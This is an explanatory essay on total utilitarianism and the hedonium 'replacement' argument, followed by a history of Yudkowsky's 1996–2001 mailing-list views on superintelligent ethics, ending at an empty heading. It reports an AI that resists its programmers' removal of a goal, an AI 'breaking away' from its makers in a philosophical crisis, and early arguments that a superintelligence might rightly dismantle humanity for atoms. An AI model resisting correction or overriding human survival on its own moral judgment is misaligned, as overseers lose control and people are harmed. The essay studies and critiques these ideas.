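# Utilitronium and the tension between total utilitarianism and human survival

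## The puzzle: why a total utilitarian might welcome a universe without humans

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which only well-being is good in itself, and the right act is the one that produces the most of it. Utilitarians agree on what "the most" means when the same people will exist whatever anyone does. But many acts affect who will exist and how many people there will be, so utilitarians also need a rule for comparing populations. Total utilitarianism has the simplest rule, which is that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being across everyone who ever exists.

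Under that rule, if machines could turn matter and energy into happiness far more efficiently than human bodies do, the largest sum might come from a universe full of happy machines, with no people. Here, "replacement" means that humanity ends and other beings with more total well-being use the resources instead. Some founders of the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) accepted a conclusion of this kind in the 1990s. Most of them later insisted on human survival, though several still took the welfare argument seriously.

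### Adding up well-being

Write w₁ for the well-being in the first individual's whole life, w₂ for the second's, and so on up to the last of N individuals. The value of an outcome is then

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

or, what comes to the same thing, V = N × Q, where Q is the average. Zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In their textbook chapter, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, compare a world of 100 people at level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both sums are 1,000, so on the total view the two worlds are equally good. It also makes no difference whether extra well-being goes to someone already alive or to someone new. Creating a person at level 100 adds 100 to the sum, while raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100 adds only 99, so the first act is slightly better.

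The formula does not define well-being. Hedonists take it to be the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists hold that several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person cares for them. The three accounts rarely lead to different answers on a question like whether to build a hospital, because healthy people tend to be happier, get more of what they want and achieve more.

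Theories of welfare favor different beings when someone can design them from scratch. A hedonist would design for pleasure. A preference theorist could design minds whose wishes take no effort to grant. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. An objective-list theorist would need minds capable of friendship and discovery, which would presumably be larger.

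### Computronium, utilitronium and hedonium

Computronium is matter arranged to be the best possible computer. Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce as much value as possible, so what it looks like depends on what one values. *Utilitronium*, a wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, for which utilitronium is paperclips. The entry adds that for more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter is best. An objective-list theorist should therefore expect the ideal universe to look more like a civilisation than a uniform substance.

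Hedonium is utilitronium for a hedonist: matter and energy arranged to produce the most pleasure. An older name is orgasmium, and writers have debated the idea under both names. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines it more exactly as the configuration of matter with the most pleasure per kilogram per second. A human brain does badly by that measure, since most of it does things other than produce pleasure.

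In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might pursue it. The AI first makes computronium and runs minds on it in states of euphoria. To save computation, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps keeping the reward circuitry but dropping memory, perception, planning and language. It simulates what remains coarsely, without the lower-level workings of neurons. It looks up stored answers instead of repeating the same computation, and it may let many minds share most of their machinery. The AI takes a shortcut only if the result still counts as pleasure under its own definition, so if that definition is slightly wrong, it could fill the universe with something that feels nothing.

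Bostrom also wrote that simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to make pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die" (quoted in Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, 2014). The AI would kill us without ill will, because it could make more pleasure from the same atoms.

### The argument for replacement

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, no matter whose well-being it is, and we ought to bring it about.
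2. Machines can have well-being.
3. Machines can have far more well-being per unit of resource than humans can.
4. Resources are finite, so whatever humans use is lost to the machines.
5. Therefore all resources should go to the machines.

The argument depends on machines being able to feel. If they cannot, a universe of computronium is worth nothing to a hedonist. Nobody knows how to settle the question, but most people who study it think machines could feel. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it is that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle, and the median answer was 90%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find such minds plausible or important.

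Shulman and Bostrom offer several independent reasons for the third premise, including energy use and speed. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has built and measured such a mind. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that beings with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would account for much of total welfare within a decade of the first digital mind. But the argument needs only that such beings are possible at some point in a very long future.

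Small numbers show how the steps combine. There are 1,000 units of energy to spend. A year of human life costs 100 units and holds 1 unit of well-being. An optimised mind yields 1 unit of well-being for every unit of energy. If all the energy goes to humans, it pays for ten years of life and the total is 10. If it all goes to optimised minds, the total is 1,000. An even split gives 5 + 500 = 505. In general, if humans get h units,

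V = h/100 + (1,000 − h) = 1,000 − 0.99h

and V is largest when h is zero. The loss of the humans does appear in this calculation, as a loss of 10 against a gain of 1,000. Suppose their end were also painful, and the pain came to ten times all the well-being they would have had. The total would drop to 900, and replacement would still win easily.

The conclusion does not depend on the hundredfold advantage. If the optimised mind yielded only 0.011 units of well-being per unit of energy, against the human's 0.01, the totals would be 11 and 10, and the best value of h would still be zero. Giving all the energy to the machines does assume constant returns, meaning that the last unit of energy they receive does as much good as the first. This assumption would be absurd for one person, who eventually gains nothing from more food, but it is natural for machines. The next unit of energy can run one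 more mind, and on the total view the billionth happy mind adds as much as the first.

### The utility monster and the crowd

Philosophers had considered this kind of argument before anyone applied it to computers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being who gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Because giving the monster everything would maximise total utility, Nozick concluded that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He meant this as a refutation of the theory. The argument for replacing humans with hedonium has the same structure, except that someone might build hedonium.

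Derek Parfit, whose work founded modern population ethics, thought Nozick's example was weak. For the monster to outweigh all of mankind, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) objected that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, which makes the example a poor test of a moral principle.

But Parfit went on to show that a large number of lives can raise total happiness just as intense happiness can. He compared ten billion people who have a very high quality of life with a much larger population, Z, whose members never suffer but have nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". Although each life in Z is barely worth living, Z's total happiness is greater if Z is large enough, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each might hold the most milk. Parfit called Z "another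 Utility Monster", and this one is easy to imagine because it requires only a great many drab lives. The total view implies that some such Z would be better than the ten billion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is still the best-known objection to the total view.

Parfit did not think anyone would face this choice in practice. He explains in a footnote that much of what a person consumes only raises their life to the point where it is worth living, which adds nothing to the net sum. A planet crammed with barely tolerable lives would use most of its resources on this upkeep. Bostrom's stripped-down minds would need almost none of it, so a designer would no longer have to choose between many lives and good ones, and hedonium minds could be both vast in number and blissful. Someone who rejects Z because its lives are drab therefore needs a different objection to hedonium,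 perhaps to how little such a mind contains besides pleasure, or to what happens to the people.

Luca Stroppa, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, disputes that the crowd is a fairer test than the monster. He replies that the numbers needed for Z are as hard to imagine as the monster's bliss, and that in both cases we can still grasp that no amount would be enough. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa also separates two situations that the original example combines. Nozick's monster takes resources from living people, so a critic can object to the harm and inequality. Stroppa instead imagines a monster living alone in a world where nobody else ever existed. It takes nothing from anyone, and the total view still ranks that world above any population of happy people, provided the monster is happy enough.

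Machines might replace humans by seizing what living people need, or a last human generation might choose to have no children and leave everything to the machines. Most people would find the second far less horrible. A total utilitarian can count the fear and pain of the first against it, but if the future is long enough, total well-being is almost the same in both cases.

### Where one can resist

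The most direct way to block the argument is to deny the first premise by taking a person-affecting view: morality concerns people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. Jan Narveson's slogan, which Chappell and colleagues quote, is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". In an early reply to Narveson, Parfit contrasted two principles, "We ought to increase happiness" and "It is better to do what affects people for the better". Part of the view's appeal is the complaint that the total view treats persons, in the words of *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, as "mere containers of impersonal good". A person-affecting view reverses the verdict in the worked example. The 1,000 units belong to minds that would otherwise never have existed, so creating them is no gain, while the ten human life-years are a real loss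 to someone. In its simplest version, however, the view implies that a future of wonderful lives is no better than a future in which different people have much worse lives that are still worth living, which Chappell and colleagues think plainly false. It may also protect humans only temporarily, because once the machines exist, morality concerns them too.

People who think that freedom or the continuation of human culture matters apart from anyone's well-being also deny the first premise, as do people who would add up well-being differently for different groups. Those who propose that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's considered wishes dispute only the second half of that premise, the step from "this outcome is best" to "bring it about". Those who appeal to moral uncertainty accept that the premise may be true but deny that anyone is sure enough of it to act on it irreversibly. Sceptics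 about machine consciousness deny the second premise. A more practical worry about the third is that the machines that actually displaced humanity might not be the happy ones in the argument.

The astronomical waste argument, which is based on how much well-being an empty universe forgoes, is compatible with all the premises. It implies that a total utilitarian should first make sure that intelligent life survives to use the resources. People who propose a human reserve, or sharing the world with digital minds, can grant that machines feel and that they use resources better. They reject the word "all" in the conclusion, and they draw on the fourth premise to do so, because resources are finite but so plentiful that humans could live well on a tiny share.

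## Superintelligence as the judge of right and wrong, 1996 to 1999

The Extropians were a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In the 1990s they did much of their arguing on an internet mailing list. They often discussed the Singularity, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which minds smarter than any human appear and the future stops being predictable. List members called such minds Powers, a word from one of Vinge's novels.

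In November 1996 the seventeen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute to work on superhuman AI, announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity" on a mailing list. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the essay contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called it interim because he did not know what life was for and thought a smarter mind could find out.

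In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) compared the list's talk of the Singularity to talk of the Rapture. He was agreeing with Anders Sandberg, who saw no more support for the Singularity than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Yudkowsky had already declared that "the Powers will be ethical", and he gave his reasons the day after Forste's post.

In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky argued that each goal serves a further one until the chain ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there. For example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop their nose itching, and wants that because they dislike itching. He thought a mind that questions its goals would notice that these final ones have no justification, and would look for a goal that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, likened it to a First Cause, and thought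 it would be the same for every observer. A Power (a superintelligence) questions everything, so it would search for this goal and act on it, provided that the goal could override whatever its makers had built in. For that reason, he warned against programming an AI with anything like the Laws of Robotics.

The argument shows at most that a Power would look for the Meaning, not that the Meaning exists or would be good for anyone. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked how Yudkowsky could admit to not knowing the Meaning and still assume that a Power that found it would be ethical. Sullivan replied only "I care" to Yudkowsky's statement that if human lives had no objective meaning then, "ethically speaking", he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

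At this stage Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because he believed that human lives had meaning and that the Powers would know it. But Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted him conceding that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics, and remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" would turn the thread into theology.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his confidence to his childhood. His parents told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that people who said so did not understand intelligence. When someone objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he took it as another denial of intelligence's importance. He recalls thinking that anyone who doubted the connection should try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, and that superintelligence must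 therefore imply "supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows only that ethics requires some intelligence, not that intelligence makes someone ethical, since a confidence trickster can understand the Prisoner's Dilemma too.

### Facts that nobody was consulted about

The fullest statement of the moral theory behind this is *Ethics and Morality* (October 1997), which Yudkowsky began with physics. Quantum mechanics relies on complex numbers, although nobody can picture 2 + 3i cows and evolution never prepared anyone to try. The laws of physics hold regardless of what humans find natural. He wrote that right and wrong are objective facts in the same way, and that no agent of any kind had any part in deciding them.

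Yudkowsky suggested asking religious friends whether God could make the Holocaust good by decree. Anyone who answers no accepts that right and wrong do not depend on God's will, and Yudkowsky thought it followed that they do not depend on human wishes either. He recognized that this position was frightening. If moral truth is independent of us, our moral beliefs could be far from it, and he accepted that, for all anyone knew, the Holocaust was wonderful and liberty the greatest evil. He did not claim to know better, and compared people asked about ethics to a Newtonian physicist asked about the true nature of time.

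He also held that goals are true or false, just as beliefs are. On this view, someone who clings to the goals evolution supplied is like someone who clings to the belief that the Earth is flat. The theory is dangerous to humanity because it makes the wish for humanity to survive one more opinion that might be mistaken.

John K Clark, another member of the list, thought objective morality was "a dead duck". If it existed, he would expect some sign of it outside human minds, but he could not have designed a crueller way to produce intelligent life than natural selection. In *Ethics and Morality* (1997), he also asked how a universe without objective morality would differ from this one. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Ethics and Morality* (1997) that morality was a correct way of labelling events and not a force that makes good things happen, just as the existence of numbers does not create more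 objects.

Clark then pointed out that a label gives nobody a reason to act. "Good is white and bad is black" is an objective definition, but it creates no urgency about doing white things. Yudkowsky replied that there are many objective definitions but only one right one, just as Fermat's Last Theorem was either true or false before anyone had proved it. This does not answer Clark's question of why the right label should motivate anyone, because a mind can know a theorem without caring about it.

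Lee Daniel Crocker asked how anyone could test a moral claim against the objective standard. In *Re: "Morality?" - Composite Reply*, Yudkowsky (1997) admitted that nobody could yet, explaining that he was "too dumb to come up with an experimental method". Until a smarter mind invented such a method, making minds smarter would have to take its place. He called this position Externalism and said that, because life is short, its followers should work on intelligence and accept interim answers about ethics. He did not explain how people would check the result. Without a test of their own, they could not tell a superintelligence that had found the moral truth from one that had made a mistake.

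### Spare atoms

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had lost his confidence that humans would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". Earlier he had assumed that the Powers would have a reason to erase humans only if humans threatened them. Now he accepted that "simple efficiency" might be reason enough. This is the fourth premise of the argument for replacement, that resources are finite and humans are using some of them.

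Yudkowsky said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. He argued that all earlier generations had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that sooner or later some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He asked why that choice should be put off, and whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". The point about a billion years is weak by any standard that counts well-being, since a great many lives could be lived in that time. The last question is the important one, and the answer depends on whether the "something greater" is good. Yudkowsky said his commitment hardly changed as the probabilities of these dark possibilities varied between 0% and 90%, but he did not say that the Singularity would certainly kill us.

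In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer essay from the same year, Yudkowsky (1998) reduced humanity's fate to three questions about superintelligences: whether they need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they need atoms and do not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". If they need atoms and do value humans, we stay human or become superintelligent, whichever is more efficient, though perhaps only the "valuable" part of us would survive. If they value us and do not want to force anything on us, we live in a comfortable simulation until we choose to grow up. If they neither need our atoms nor value us, they probably give us all the computing capacity we want or leave us alone. He separately listed a low-probability escape, a "Mortal/Singularity Compact" under which Powers leave a small share of their resources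 to the species that made them.

He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and that the arguments changed from month to month. He also took back his 1996 slogan, or at least the reassurance it offered. When he said that the Powers would be ethical, he had not realised that he had no idea what "ethical" meant, or that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms.

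The most persistent opponent of the plan was a list member who signed himself den Otter. He wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves, by uploading their minds into computers and enhancing them step by step, before anyone built a separate AI. When someone remarked that we might not die after all, den Otter (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that we could not rely on it.

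Yudkowsky thought enhancing human brains would take too long, at least a decade per round. He believed the world was so unstable that people could effectively choose only between a Singularity and death by nuclear war or by weapons built with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He added that he trusted humans even less than AIs, and that the first enhanced humans would build an AI anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

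Den Otter described this as a disagreement about risks. He wanted to weigh the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra months or years that the slower route would take against the chance that an AI would end our existence. He added that a person could move to space in the meantime, and that "what's safer" should come before "what's easier". But he and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which outcomes were acceptable, which no estimate of risk could settle. Yudkowsky had said he might accept the Earth being scoured bare if superintelligence followed. Den Otter answered that he would not accept even an uploaded copy of himself as a continuation of his life, let alone some alien form of life. By July 1999 den Otter (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, was calling the AI-first approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost those words about trying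 to slow the Singularity down.

Yudkowsky put the view more gently for readers outside the list. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos, like that of every other species that uses technology, is "to become or create our successors". Den Otter would have agreed with the goal of becoming our successors. If we do, people alive today might go on living in some altered form, whereas if we only create our successors, they may replace us.

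### How close this was to utilitarianism

Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might rightly come to an end for the sake of something better, but his reasoning differed from a total utilitarian's. A total utilitarian holds that well-being is good and infers from this what the universe should contain, whereas Yudkowsky left the question of what is good to a superintelligence that did not yet exist. If it had found that the ultimate good was mathematical proof, or silence, he would have been committed to that instead.

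In these writings, he guessed that the superintelligence might find pleasure to be objectively good. In 1996 he mentioned pleasure as one form the Meaning of Life might take, and argued that it would then justify itself to everybody, even though each person's experience is private. In 1997 he told Clark that conscious pleasure was a plausible candidate for objective good. In 1998, *Singularity Analysis* called the felt quality of pleasure "probably the most plausible candidate".

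The guess came from a theory about consciousness. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls believing that three unexplained problems were probably linked: how conscious experience arises, how anything came to exist at all, and how an "ought" could come from anything but another "ought". He also recalls thinking that pleasure was the most likely link between experience and value. In a message of February 1997, *Re: Boredom*, he proposed engineering an objective goal out of conscious experience if none already existed, and gave the project between a 20% and a 70% chance of success, depending on his mood.

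Even if pleasure is good in itself, the total view follows only if pleasure is the only good, a new being's pleasure counts as much as an existing person's, and the best outcome is the one with the largest sum. Yudkowsky argued for none of these claims in the messages. With all three added, his position would lead to hedonium, which the superintelligence would build. He did borrow the arithmetic of expected utility, but that is a general method for choosing under uncertainty and works with any goal.

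### Why meaninglessness drops out

In December 1998 Alejandro Dubrovsky asked on the list what chain of logic led Yudkowsky to seek the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 3 December with an argument that starts from no goals at all. Either at least one goal has real value, or every goal has a value of zero. The second possibility does not affect any choice, so one can act as if the first were certain. He then argued that a superintelligence would be the best means of discovering what has value and would try to act on what it discovered, so working to build one today is worthwhile whatever the goal turns out to be.

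Let p be the probability that something has objective value. If so, let V₁ be the value of building a superintelligence and V₀ the value of not building one. Then

building: p × V₁ + (1 − p) × 0

not building: p × V₀ + (1 − p) × 0

difference: p × (V₁ − V₀)

Suppose building a superintelligence is better than not building one by 100 units if life has meaning, and neither option is better if life is meaningless. If the probability that life has meaning is 90%, the expected advantage of building is 90 units, and at 1% it is 1 unit. Building is the better option at any probability above zero, which is why Yudkowsky could call it moderately probable that life is meaningless and still not worry about it.

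An earlier version appears in the February 1997 message, where he wrote that if everything proves meaningless "we can commit suicide at leisure", whereas someone who dies before finding out, and was wrong, cannot undo it. The advice to wait is good, and it also applies to the species. A civilisation that does not yet know what has value should avoid steps that might destroy it before it finds out.

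By 1999 Yudkowsky was claiming that an AI would go through the same steps by itself. In *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (1999), he told Bostrom, who was then also active on the list, that a machine with no initial goals would derive the goal of thinking about what is valuable. In his view, a machine told to make humans happy would also derive its own priorities, which might conflict with the ones it was given. He therefore thought the argument explained both why people should build a superintelligence and why it would be ethical once built.

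The cancelling itself is sound, because a possibility drops out of a choice whenever all the options do equally well in it. As Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 critique, the shared value doesn't have to be zero. If 100 replaces both zeros above, the difference is still p × (V₁ − V₀). Utilities only rank options and show the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. In the 1990s, he says, he had thought of utility as a stuff that outcomes contain, and of a meaningless world as one where it had run out.

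The argument therefore works only if every option ties when there is no objective value. There is no reason to think they would, because people would still want things. Clark had made this point a year earlier, when he told Yudkowsky that if someone disproved objective morality, "I very much doubt you would start pushing people into gas chambers." If Yudkowsky would still refuse to do that, he would still prefer some options to others.

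Yudkowsky's answer, which he wrote to Dubrovsky, was that if there is no objective morality, then "I can do whatever I want", and he wanted to behave as though there were one. But then everyone else could do what they wanted too. Den Otter wanted to live, and if nothing is objectively right, he had no reason to give up his life for a search that Yudkowsky happened to prefer.

The arithmetic changes once preferences count. Let r be the probability that nothing has objective value but people's wishes still give reasons to act, and suppose building the machine would probably kill people who want to live, at a cost of D. The difference is now

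p × (V₁ − V₀) − r × D

If p is 10%, the gain is 100, r is 60% and the loss is 50, the expected value of building is 10 − 30 = −20, so not building is better. These numbers are invented, and it is unclear how to measure an objective good and a personal wish on one scale. But p no longer drops out of the calculation, so the decision depends heavily on how likely it is that the moral truth exists.

### Whether a superintelligence would do what is right

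Even if objective value exists, the argument still needs the machine to pursue it. In 2008 Yudkowsky reconstructed how he would once have replied to anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He would have said that such a person must think either that wiping out humanity is right, in which case there is nothing to complain about, or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason to hold back. This reply leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

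Let q be the probability that the machine pursues what is right, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. Then the difference becomes

p × (q × G − (1 − q) × L)

Here p still does not affect the choice, but q does. Building is worthwhile only if q is greater than L / (G + L). If the loss equals the gain, q must exceed 50%, and if the loss is four times the gain, q must exceed 80%.

Yudkowsky thought q was close to 1. He argued in *Singularity Analysis* that as a mind redesigns itself, goals without a justification will at some stage disappear for good, and only justified goals will survive. He gave an 85% chance that there is a level of intelligence at which justified goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design, and thought they would almost certainly win even if there is no such level. He called it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would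 keep the goals its programmers gave it, and considered attempts to arrange this incredibly dangerous.

All of this assumes that a goal without a justification is unstable. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't need a reason for that goal. It might notice that it has none and keep making paperclips, since giving up the goal would lead to fewer of them. Yudkowsky traced the mistake to his idea of "should". He had thought of it as pure compellingness, which would bind any mind that worked it out. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to persuade any mind would be about what humans mean by "right".

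Bostrom made the objection at the time, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December. He wrote that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, he argued, and he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold. The next day Bostrom (1998) granted that a superintelligence could work out what humans mean by "good", but he still wanted its makers to build moral values in. The following February, in *RE: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, Bostrom (1999) wrote, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." He wanted AIs to care about human rights the way most people care about their children.

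He also proposed a precaution that Yudkowsky could accept without giving up his own theory. The machine's makers would give it respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but leave it free to think about morality and to change its values once it was wise enough. The machine should then discover any objective morality that exists and correct its makers' mistakes, and humans would have some protection if none exists. Nothing would be lost by taking the precaution if Yudkowsky's theory was true, and it might save everyone if the theory was false. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, though he worried that a conflict between built-in goals and reasoned ones might drive the AI insane.

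In the same debate, Yudkowsky listed the fundamental values he had held in turn: to eat, sleep and survive, then to serve humanity, then to bring about a Singularity, and now to "do what is right". Bostrom, in *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999), said the last sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is vacuous. Yudkowsky assured him that he did not intend to let selfish, badly programmed subhuman minds wipe out humanity. Bostrom was glad to hear it and asked whether this also applied to superhuman minds, since he did not want to be wiped out by those either.

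## From moral truth to human wishes, 2000 to 2004

In 2000 Yudkowsky asked himself much the same question that den Otter and Bostrom had been asking him. He recalls in his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless".

He still believed that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He had also concluded that there were no legitimate grounds for quarreling over who built it, since it would do the right thing whoever made it. His first answer to the new question was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But people who wanted to live regardless would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them. That conflict could delay superintelligence even if life did have meaning, so he had a reason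 to care about these preferences even on his own theory.

Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die even in a meaningless universe. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you for altruistic reasons should actually be doing what he thinks he is doing. Keeping quiet would not solve the problem, because Yudkowsky tried to live as if anyone might read his thoughts at any time.

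Yudkowsky therefore began to design a backup morality, a set of goals for the AI to use if superintelligences do not derive goals from pure logic. He expected this to be a small repair to a nearly perfect theory. Until then he had left the whole content of morality for the machine to discover, but now he had to describe some of it in terms a programmer could use. He already knew that labelling code "good" does not give a program any idea of goodness. He credits this work, more than his reasons for starting it, with making morality less mysterious to him.

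Yudkowsky (2001) gave a slightly different account at the time. In a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote that he changed his mind when he realised that even an objective morality, if anyone found one, might require "a certain amount of seed content". A mind would need some starting goals or standards before it could recognise the moral truth or care about it. He could then accept that objective morality might be impossible and ask what would still be worth wanting. His 1998 argument had skipped that question by giving every option a value of zero if life is meaningless. The two accounts are compatible, since anyone trying to write down a backup morality would soon notice how much a mind needs to start with.

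### Human survival in the plans of 1999 to 2001

In his plans from these years, Yudkowsky had required little of a superintelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to build a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure was any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for good. Billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure", because he thought most of his allies wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible.

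By these definitions, a superintelligence that killed and replaced humanity would probably be only a partial failure, since the Singularity would already have happened. The AI's own goal was to be "better thinking", which meant getting better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. Once it was clever enough, it would decide what to do next. Yudkowsky hoped for a good result, and imagined tiny machines disabling nuclear weapons and an end to the 150,000 human deaths that occur every day. But he expected a war fought with nanotechnology if AI came too late, and wrote that we could not be picky about what kind of Singularity we got.

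*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works toward it. Under a principle Yudkowsky called Globalism, a Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, but had to accept that they would die too. He called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity". He thought all of humanity might share it as a goal even if extinction were certain, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

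He much preferred what he called Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and character for every human being. He contrasted it with "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures", so he clearly did not see hedonium as paradise. But in the edition he revised in April 2001, he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good. If superintelligences broke humans up for spare atoms, he wrote, perhaps they would be right, and humans enhanced enough to understand the issues "would agree and commit suicide". If there was no ultimate good, however, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose, so human survival had become his fallback.

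### An AI that treats its goals as guesses

*Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, was Yudkowsky's book-length attempt to design an AI that benefits humans without harming them. By then he considered objective morality "probably nonexistent". He defined it as a set of purely factual statements that would persuade any general intelligence, even one with no initial preferences, to pursue a particular goal.

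Without such a truth to correct the machine, its makers' mistakes could last forever. Yudkowsky explained why with the example of an AI that has three goals and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that the third is a mistake and try to remove it. If they succeed, the AI's future self will pursue only two goals. By the AI's present standards, that is worse than pursuing all three, so it stops them.

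His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about what its goals should be. The AI assumes that there is something called Friendliness and treats its current goals as hypotheses about it, much as a scientist treats a theory as a hypothesis about the world. Statements by the programmers then count as evidence. In one of his examples, the AI thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly object in only 9 of those. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000. If the AI hears an objection, the probability that the action is unFriendly is

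9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9%

One objection is enough to reverse the AI's opinion. It accepts correction willingly because it wants to do what is really Friendly and thinks the programmers know more about that than it does. Uncertainty about its goals makes no difference to most choices, since it affects all the options equally, but it does matter when an action would cut the AI off from further evidence. An AI that thinks its goals are 90% likely to be right has a reason to keep listening, because there is a 10% chance they are wrong.

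The scheme relies on the AI trusting its programmers, and that trust is based partly on their own assurances. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and thought no design could avoid it. If the AI independently estimates a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded about their own reliability, nothing they tell it can raise its trust above 99.8%. The scheme also gives the AI less reason to listen to them as it becomes more certain of its goals, even if those goals are wrong.

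Yudkowsky used the term "philosophical crisis" for a discovery that makes an AI break away from its programmers. His examples included catching the programmers in a deliberate lie and finding an objective morality. Such a crisis looks like a catastrophic failure, "except that the AI is right", and a sensible human who checked the AI's reasoning would find no error. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to cope equally well whether or not an objective morality existed, and to rewrite itself if its makers had misunderstood its purpose. It seems to follow that a properly built Friendly AI would replace humanity if the moral truth called for it.

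Elsewhere in the book he treated human survival as part of what the word "Friendly" means. He thought even an AI that outgrew its makers' philosophy should still match our intuitions on matters "such as not killing off humans". He required the AI's idea of Friendliness to be at least as definite as human intuitions, and guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem. The two commitments conflict only if an objective morality exists and demands our extinction. Yudkowsky could accept that conflict because he doubted that an objective morality existed.

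If there was no objective morality, the AI would have to get its standards from people. Yudkowsky proposed combining the traits that nearly all humans share. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each person's centre on someone different, while altruistic wishes would add up because they point in the same direction. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser. The AI could then improve its philosophy as a human philosopher does, by using some of its principles to criticise others. This is close to what Bostrom had asked for in 1999, an AI that starts with humane values and is free to revise them, except that Yudkowsky's AI would revise them by human standards unless it discovered an objective morality.

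### Coherent extrapolated volition

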